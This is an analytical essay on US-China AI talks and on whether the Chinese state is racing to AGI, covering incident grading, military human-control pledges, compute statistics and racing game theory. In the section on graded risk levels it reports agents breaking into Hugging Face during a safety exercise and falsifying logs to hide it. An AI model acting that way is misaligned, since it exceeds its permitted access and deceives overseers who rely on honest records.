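The talks had begun before the summit at which the leaders announced them. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had just held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, led it. The dialogue was the first within the trade consultations, but officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

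In public, Chinese officials explain their participation in the AI dialogue with the United States mostly in terms of international order. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo as saying that the dialogue would help make AI serve everyone. He linked it to a stable relationship with Washington, based on mutual respect and reciprocity, and to Beijing's wish for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI.

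China also has other motives for the talks. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supports talks to prevent misuse, but accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It calls for cooperation to come first, competition to have limits and disagreements to be 可控, which here means "manageable" and does not refer to controlling AI systems. Holding the talks within the trade consultations makes it convenient for Beijing to complain about chips. It also presents China as America's equal in AI, which may benefit Beijing even if the talks achieve little.

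These motives don't rule out real concern about accidents. American officials had their own motives too, and Trump agreed to the dialogue while promising to stay ahead. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent thought later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China would be as exposed to these dangers as the United States.

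### Liu Chong's graded risk levels

The incident channel is of little use until the governments agree on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which events would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations proposes grading AI risks by level instead of drawing one red line. The institute is a think-tank attached to China's Ministry of State Security, so his idea is more likely to reach officials than an ordinary academic's, but he isn't speaking for the government.

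One advantage of grading is that the two governments could respond to minor incidents without first settling the hardest question, which is what they would never tolerate. American experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested incidents that could fit on such a scale. The levels and most of the responses below are only an illustration, and are neither Liu's nor VOA's:

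| Level | Incident | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI agent enters a website in the other country without permission | Technical staff exchange a notice |
| 2 | An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a hospital | Senior officials speak the same day |
| 3 | AI interferes with the systems that control nuclear weapons | The two leaders speak at once |

The lowest level is already realistic. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before it could report such a case to the other. China has some basis for such rules, because its cybersecurity rules already sort ordinary incidents into four levels and set deadlines for reporting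 the more serious ones.

However, a graded scale would limit development less than a red line, which prohibits something outright. Both countries could agree on how to respond to each kind of event and follow the scale perfectly while building ever more capable systems. The scale would limit development only if the response at the top level were to stop development. Governments would probably find a scale easier to accept because it restricts them less.

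### Shenzhen and the November meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement would go well beyond the November 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is not in any written statement from the meeting.

In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the agreement's scope first with the phrase "any military decisions" and then with "no major military operation". The difference could be large, because a system that shoots down an incoming missile makes a military decision but hardly launches a major operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises another unanswered question about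 whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Xinhua, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary included no particular limit on military systems. Without a text, outsiders can't tell whether Xi accepted everything Bessent described or Bessent turned a general remark about human control into a specific military promise.

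A firm rule on human involvement would matter to the People's Liberation Army, which wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents. An officer who has four seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, warned in VOA's report on the Shenzhen meeting that commanders under pressure may simply rely on a machine's recommendation unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

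Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The American government, too, was treating human control as a condition for using AI, not as a reason to build less of it.

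The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News. On 10 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that there had been technical-level conversations but that the governments had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said the same day that he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

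Neither government appears to have published an account of that session, so it is unclear whether it took place or what it achieved. Beforehand, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think-tank, had told VOA that she expected no major breakthrough in November. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

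## How far official wording shows what the Chinese state will do

The 15th Five-Year Plan gives general AI half a sentence and devotes far more space to getting AI into factories and public services. Many analysts infer from texts like this that the Chinese state is not racing to build AGI, though whether they are right depends partly on what counts as racing.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing to AGI if its main motive in developing the most capable AI is to get there first. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. A country can therefore spend heavily on AI, and hope to outsell everyone, without racing in this sense.

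They also think that a race needs a definite finish, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. For AGI, the finish would be a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take control of everyone else. That makes a race to AGI a relative but bounded goal, whereas endless growth through AI is an open-ended goal but not a race. So China's goals could still be open-ended even if it is not racing to AGI.

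### From documents to behaviour

The usual inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese plans steer officials and public money.
2. The plans put the spread of AI well ahead of AGI.
3. A state racing to AGI would set up a large central project to build it, and no such project is visible.
4. The Chinese state is therefore not racing to AGI.

There is good evidence for the first premise. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how provinces usually have to commit some of their own money to get money from the national AI fund. Many cities also issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, has the same priorities as the State Council and pays companies to act on them. A company receives 1 million yuan for making its model open source and 5 million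 for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

This steering is fairly loose, though, because a company can use a voucher to train any model it likes. But a typical voucher is worth only $140,000 to $200,000, which wouldn't buy much of a frontier training run.

Earlier plans and speeches support the second premise, so most of the dispute is about the third. Not seeing a central project is evidence that none exists only if outsiders would notice one. A country might also race without a central project by leaving the work to its companies.

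The conclusion covers only the present. American Affairs argues that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach to AI and is supporting several, including large language models and robots that learn from the physical world. If so, the plans are cautious about AGI because the leadership hasn't decided what to do, and it could still choose to race to build AGI.

### ChinaTalk's debate, with 2026 figures

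A staged debate that ChinaTalk published in April 2025 is the fullest early statement of both sides. A "Believer" argues that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic" doubts it.

When the Believer cites the 2017 plan and the Politburo's sentence on general AI, the Skeptic points to what officials did next. The science ministry's AI megaproject spent about $300 million on dozens of small studies. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects in that round aimed for data centres with only 1,024 chips. In early 2025 Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report, which then promoted AI phones and computers.

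The Believer has a stronger case on funding. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and Alibaba soon promised 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three. The Skeptic answers that the bank's money would also go to robots, new materials and much else. The bank's support, at $28 billion a year, was also far below the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre venture, intended to spend.

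ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that the evidence was a snapshot from early 2025. Much of it has since changed:

| Evidence | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | No cluster of 100,000 chips; many small, underused ones | 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each |
| Growth in computing | Over 1 million AI chips added in 2024 | Capacity up 146% in a year |
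| State funds | 1 trillion yuan over five years from one bank | A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan is also running |
| Leading models | DeepSeek's R1 surprises American investors | Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranks third in the world in July, ninth by mid-September |

The computing figures come from Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*, a Russian report on a speech by Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development. He put China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops (quintillion calculations a second) at the end of September 2026. Xinhua had reported 2,185 exaflops for the end of June.

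This weakens the Skeptic's claim that China scatters its chips too thinly to matter, but doesn't refute it. Fifty-two sites is still a lot, and the count doesn't show whether any of them has 100,000 chips or whether one laboratory can use a whole site.

Liu also forecast that capacity would approach 10,000 exaflops by 2030 and that 85 per cent of it would go to running AI models. That share fits a policy of diffusion, though running and training models are hard to separate, since developers now run models partly to generate training material. The forecast implies growth of about 37 per cent a year, but at the recent pace China would pass 10,000 exaflops in the spring of 2028. This may therefore be another cautious forecast that the industry exceeds, as happened with solar power.

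State funding is larger than the debate suggested. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times article relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. But that averages only about $8 billion a year, while private investors in the United States put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone.

Company spending is the hardest item to update. Alibaba's pledge averages $17.5 billion a year, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly planning to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings. That is about sixteen times the two Chinese figures combined. On this evidence, the Skeptic is still right that Chinese investors are not betting on AGI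 on anything like the American scale.

### Words for foreign readers

Officials may write cautiously because they know foreigners are reading. In 2018, after the American government complained about the industrial plan Made in China 2025, Chinese officials and state media largely stopped mentioning it, but many of its policies continued. The Skeptic quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's assurance that China "will not blindly follow trends", and the Believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington.

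The main evidence about China's aims is a set of instructions to its own officials, who would do the wrong things if those instructions left out the real goal. American Affairs notes that the AI Plus document doesn't mention competition or America. The State Council may have left them out from tact, but that wouldn't explain why Hangzhou pays five times as much for factory products as for open models.

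Chinese officials sound harsher at home than abroad. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk in a Chinese cybersecurity magazine. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which draws on Newsweek, he put threats to the Party's political security first and also listed foreign export controls and AI in warfare. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that in the same month a top Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

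Foreign audiences therefore probably hear a gentler version of China's views on rivalry, but there is less evidence that they hear a different version of its views on AGI. The officials in both reports worry about control, dependence and falling behind, and none of them calls for a race to AGI.

### Decisions outsiders can't see

Foreigners can't read the Politburo's internal papers, and the public summaries of its meetings are short. China's leaders have kept a decision of this size secret before. They decided in January 1955 to build an atomic bomb, almost ten years before the first test.

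A government can hide a decision more easily than the chips, electricity and engineers needed to carry it out. Rendall and colleagues observe that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. Most leading Chinese models are still free to download, even for American competitors. A government trying to reach AGI first would have good reason to stop its companies from giving their work away.

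The lack of a visible project is decent evidence against an all-out race but poor evidence against a smaller secret programme. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, so a secret cluster of 100,000 would have needed less than a tenth of that year's supply. Outsiders could plausibly miss a cluster of that size, especially if the army ran it. Matching the biggest American companies would probably take a project several times as large, which outsiders would find harder to miss.

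### Unwilling or unable?

China's modest aims may just reflect a shortage of chips. The Believer argues that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let them buy the chips. Chan partly agrees. He thinks the controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete with American ones on computing power. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* identifies advanced chips and memory as the binding limit. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra power can't make up for the shortage of chips.

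Some Chinese experts say much the same. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarises an October 2026 article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. Liu wants to link computing centres across the country so they can work together, partly because China lacks advanced chips.

If scarcity is the whole explanation, official wording is a poor guide to the future, because the aims would grow as soon as the chips arrived. These observations would help to tell the two explanations apart:

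| What happens | If the state is unwilling to race | If it is willing but short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Better foreign chips go on sale | It limits imports, or lets any company buy them | It buys all it can for the leading laboratories |
| Chinese chips improve | Most of the new capacity goes to everyday services | Training runs grow as fast as the supply |
| Chips stay scarce | Provinces and industries share them out | One or two laboratories get most of them |
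| Data centres stand half empty | It leaves them as they are | It moves the chips to whoever is training the largest models |

When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Chan. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would be unlikely to limit imports of chips that its laboratories wanted. But if it expected AGI in fifteen years, the same decision could be a sensible way to prepare for a long race, because a country with its own chip industry can't be cut off from chips.

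The other evidence also suggests unwillingness. The large sites are spread out, many data centres were underused in early 2025, and Liu Wenqiang expects most capacity in 2030 to be used for running models. But each fact could have another explanation. For instance, the sites may be spread out because provincial governments want their own data centres, and some of the idle chips may have been too weak for anyone to want.

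A chip shortage also can't explain why the state shares out the chips it has. A country that badly wanted to reach AGI first would have more reason to concentrate its chips if it had few of them than if it had many.

The Chinese state looks mostly unwilling to pursue open-ended goals for AI, while several Chinese companies look willing but unable. Qian reports that a lack of computing power leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, which is one reason the laboratories struggle to attract people from America.

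### Companies that want AGI anyway

Liang Wenfeng has said DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal, and Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. But Robin Li, the head of Baidu, thinks today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to build it.

By November 2026, some Chinese companies were talking about AI that improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Chinese companies, in jacquesthibs's impression, now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

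None of this changes the conclusion about the state. An entrepreneur's ambition isn't a national goal, and the head of DeepSeek has complained that Chinese investors want quick profits. But other countries care about what China builds as well as what its government intends. If DeepSeek built AGI in 2029, they would still worry even if AGI was not a goal in any national plan.

Private ambition also weakens the third premise, because a government can let companies take the risk and step in if one succeeds. Beijing has shown that it can rein in a technology company, as it did with Alibaba a few years after a premier had praised its founder, Jack Ma. The United States has no central AGI project either, and few people take this as proof that it isn't racing.

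Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones but seem to find it hard to take the lead. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking service, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That month three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by "distillation", training one model on another's output. Distillation is more useful for keeping up than for overtaking. Chan thinks it explains only part of the Chinese laboratories' success, since they also publish real innovations.

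### Whose race is it?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and they think it resembles earlier cases in which people with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise calls the story powerful but misleading.

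Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that such a race could matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country make its advantage permanent. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and probably the best-known advocate of racing, on what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilises to reach AGI. So in 2024 even Aschenbrenner treated China's entry into the race as still to come.

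Qian's related explanation is that Americans often mistake ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements, and then see them as confirming a fear of losing. Readers of the 2017 plan have often made this mistake, which is the opposite of ignoring the documents.

Americans with a financial stake in a story about China could still be right, and Chinese leaders readily talk about rivalry without American prompting. Expert opinion may also be changing. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several experts had insisted "for a long time" that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything.

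Chan thinks China is running several other races, including one for efficiency and one for users. DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning, probably with far less computing power, and Alibaba has halved the memory its models need by storing their numbers less precisely. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's free Qwen model for customer service. Chinese companies are also putting AI into physical products, such as cars, robots and phones that can order dinner. Chan thinks both the shortage of chips and government policy pushed Chinese companies in these directions.

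This describes what most Chinese companies are doing better than a race to AGI does. But it doesn't make China's goals look more bounded, because a race to be cheaper or to sell more robots has no end point. The race for efficiency also isn't fully separate from AGI, since a lab that needs half as many chips for each model can use the rest to train a better one.

### How the race story could come true

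Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign yet that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warned in October 2026 that it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

Game theory shows how this might happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country's results look like this:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
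|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Here racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. If this were the real situation, stories about a race would make no difference, since both countries would race anyway.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing is dangerous even for the winner, who might lose control of the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that this danger lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of both countries racing from 2 to 1. Holding back is now better if the other country holds back (3 to 2), but racing is still better if the other country races (1 to 0).

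China's choice then depends on how likely it thinks it is that America is racing. If it puts the chance at 40 per cent, holding back is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and racing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so it holds back. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so it races. China wants the same things in both cases, but it races once it puts the chance above 50 per cent.

A state that wants only enough AI for its factories and hospitals has a bounded goal, but that goal can become open-ended if the state starts to judge what is enough by how much its rival has. China's nuclear forces may be a precedent. For decades China kept a few hundred warheads at most, enough to retaliate. The US Defense Department estimates that it had more than 600 by mid-2024, and many analysts attribute the increase partly to better American missile defences.

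Something similar may have begun in September 2026. Qian points out that Dario Amodei, in his essay on slowing AI down, also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". According to Vesti, the Chinese tabloid Global Times replied that the proposal had a hidden agenda against Chinese AI. Mint found that the people building and regulating China's leading models weren't going to slow down while American laboratories refined theirs.

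Thompson often hears Americans argue that they can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. A Chinese official could make the same argument about America. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for America to slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

Still, Rendall and colleagues are warning about what might happen, and so far American pressure seems to have pushed Beijing mainly towards making its own chips. They also suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen it. Chinese leaders who see it that way would have little reason to race for it, whatever they think America is doing.

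### Signs of a change in late 2026

ChinaTalk said in advance that it would revise its view if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their tone in public. Both conditions matter because China centralises things fairly often, and officials' language can harden without any shift in funding.

The Chinese state did do some centralising in 2026. Enikos reports that Xi Jinping, visiting a technology park in February, praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. In July officials presented a plan to join the country's computing power into one national grid (China Daily, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, 2026). In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for an integrated computing network. Later that month, Ding Xuexiang attended the launch of National Data Group, a state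 company that will pool data from different industries and regions. He called it a strategic decision at the highest level, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

The stated purpose of these projects is almost the opposite of an AGI project's. Planners want computing power to be a public utility that everyone can use as easily as switching on a light, and the data company is meant to help industries share their data. Xi visited Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, a week after the October guidelines came out. According to Ginger River Review, he warned there against disorderly expansion, which a leader who wanted as much computing power as possible would be unlikely to do.

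Local governments were also still building their own computing capacity. Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI*, reports that the city of Beijing aimed to add 50 exaflops in the second half of the year. The country as a whole added about 400 exaflops in the third quarter alone.

However, the government could later use the grid to combine scattered chips for one enormous training run without moving them, if training across distant sites works at full scale. Liu Yunjie cites tests in which centres 2,000 kilometres apart trained a model at 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single site. He advocates for the network, so his figure needs independent confirmation. If he is right, scattered chips will become weaker evidence that China isn't racing.

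The change in tone is harder to interpret. On 16 November *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. The warning did not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on this danger in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

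As ChinaTalk's Believer pointed out, people don't usually worry about AI ending humanity unless they think very powerful AI is possible. The *Qiushi* article is therefore modest evidence that belief in very powerful AI is spreading near the top of the Party. Leaders who held that belief would have more reason both to build such AI first and to agree on limits with the United States.

Both of ChinaTalk's conditions were partly met by late November, but the two changes don't yet point to the same policy, because the computing network is for general use and the new language is about danger. The evidence of a race would be much clearer if the state gave one laboratory most of the best chips, set a target for what Chinese models must be able to do, or told companies to stop publishing them. The measures announced that autumn included none of these.
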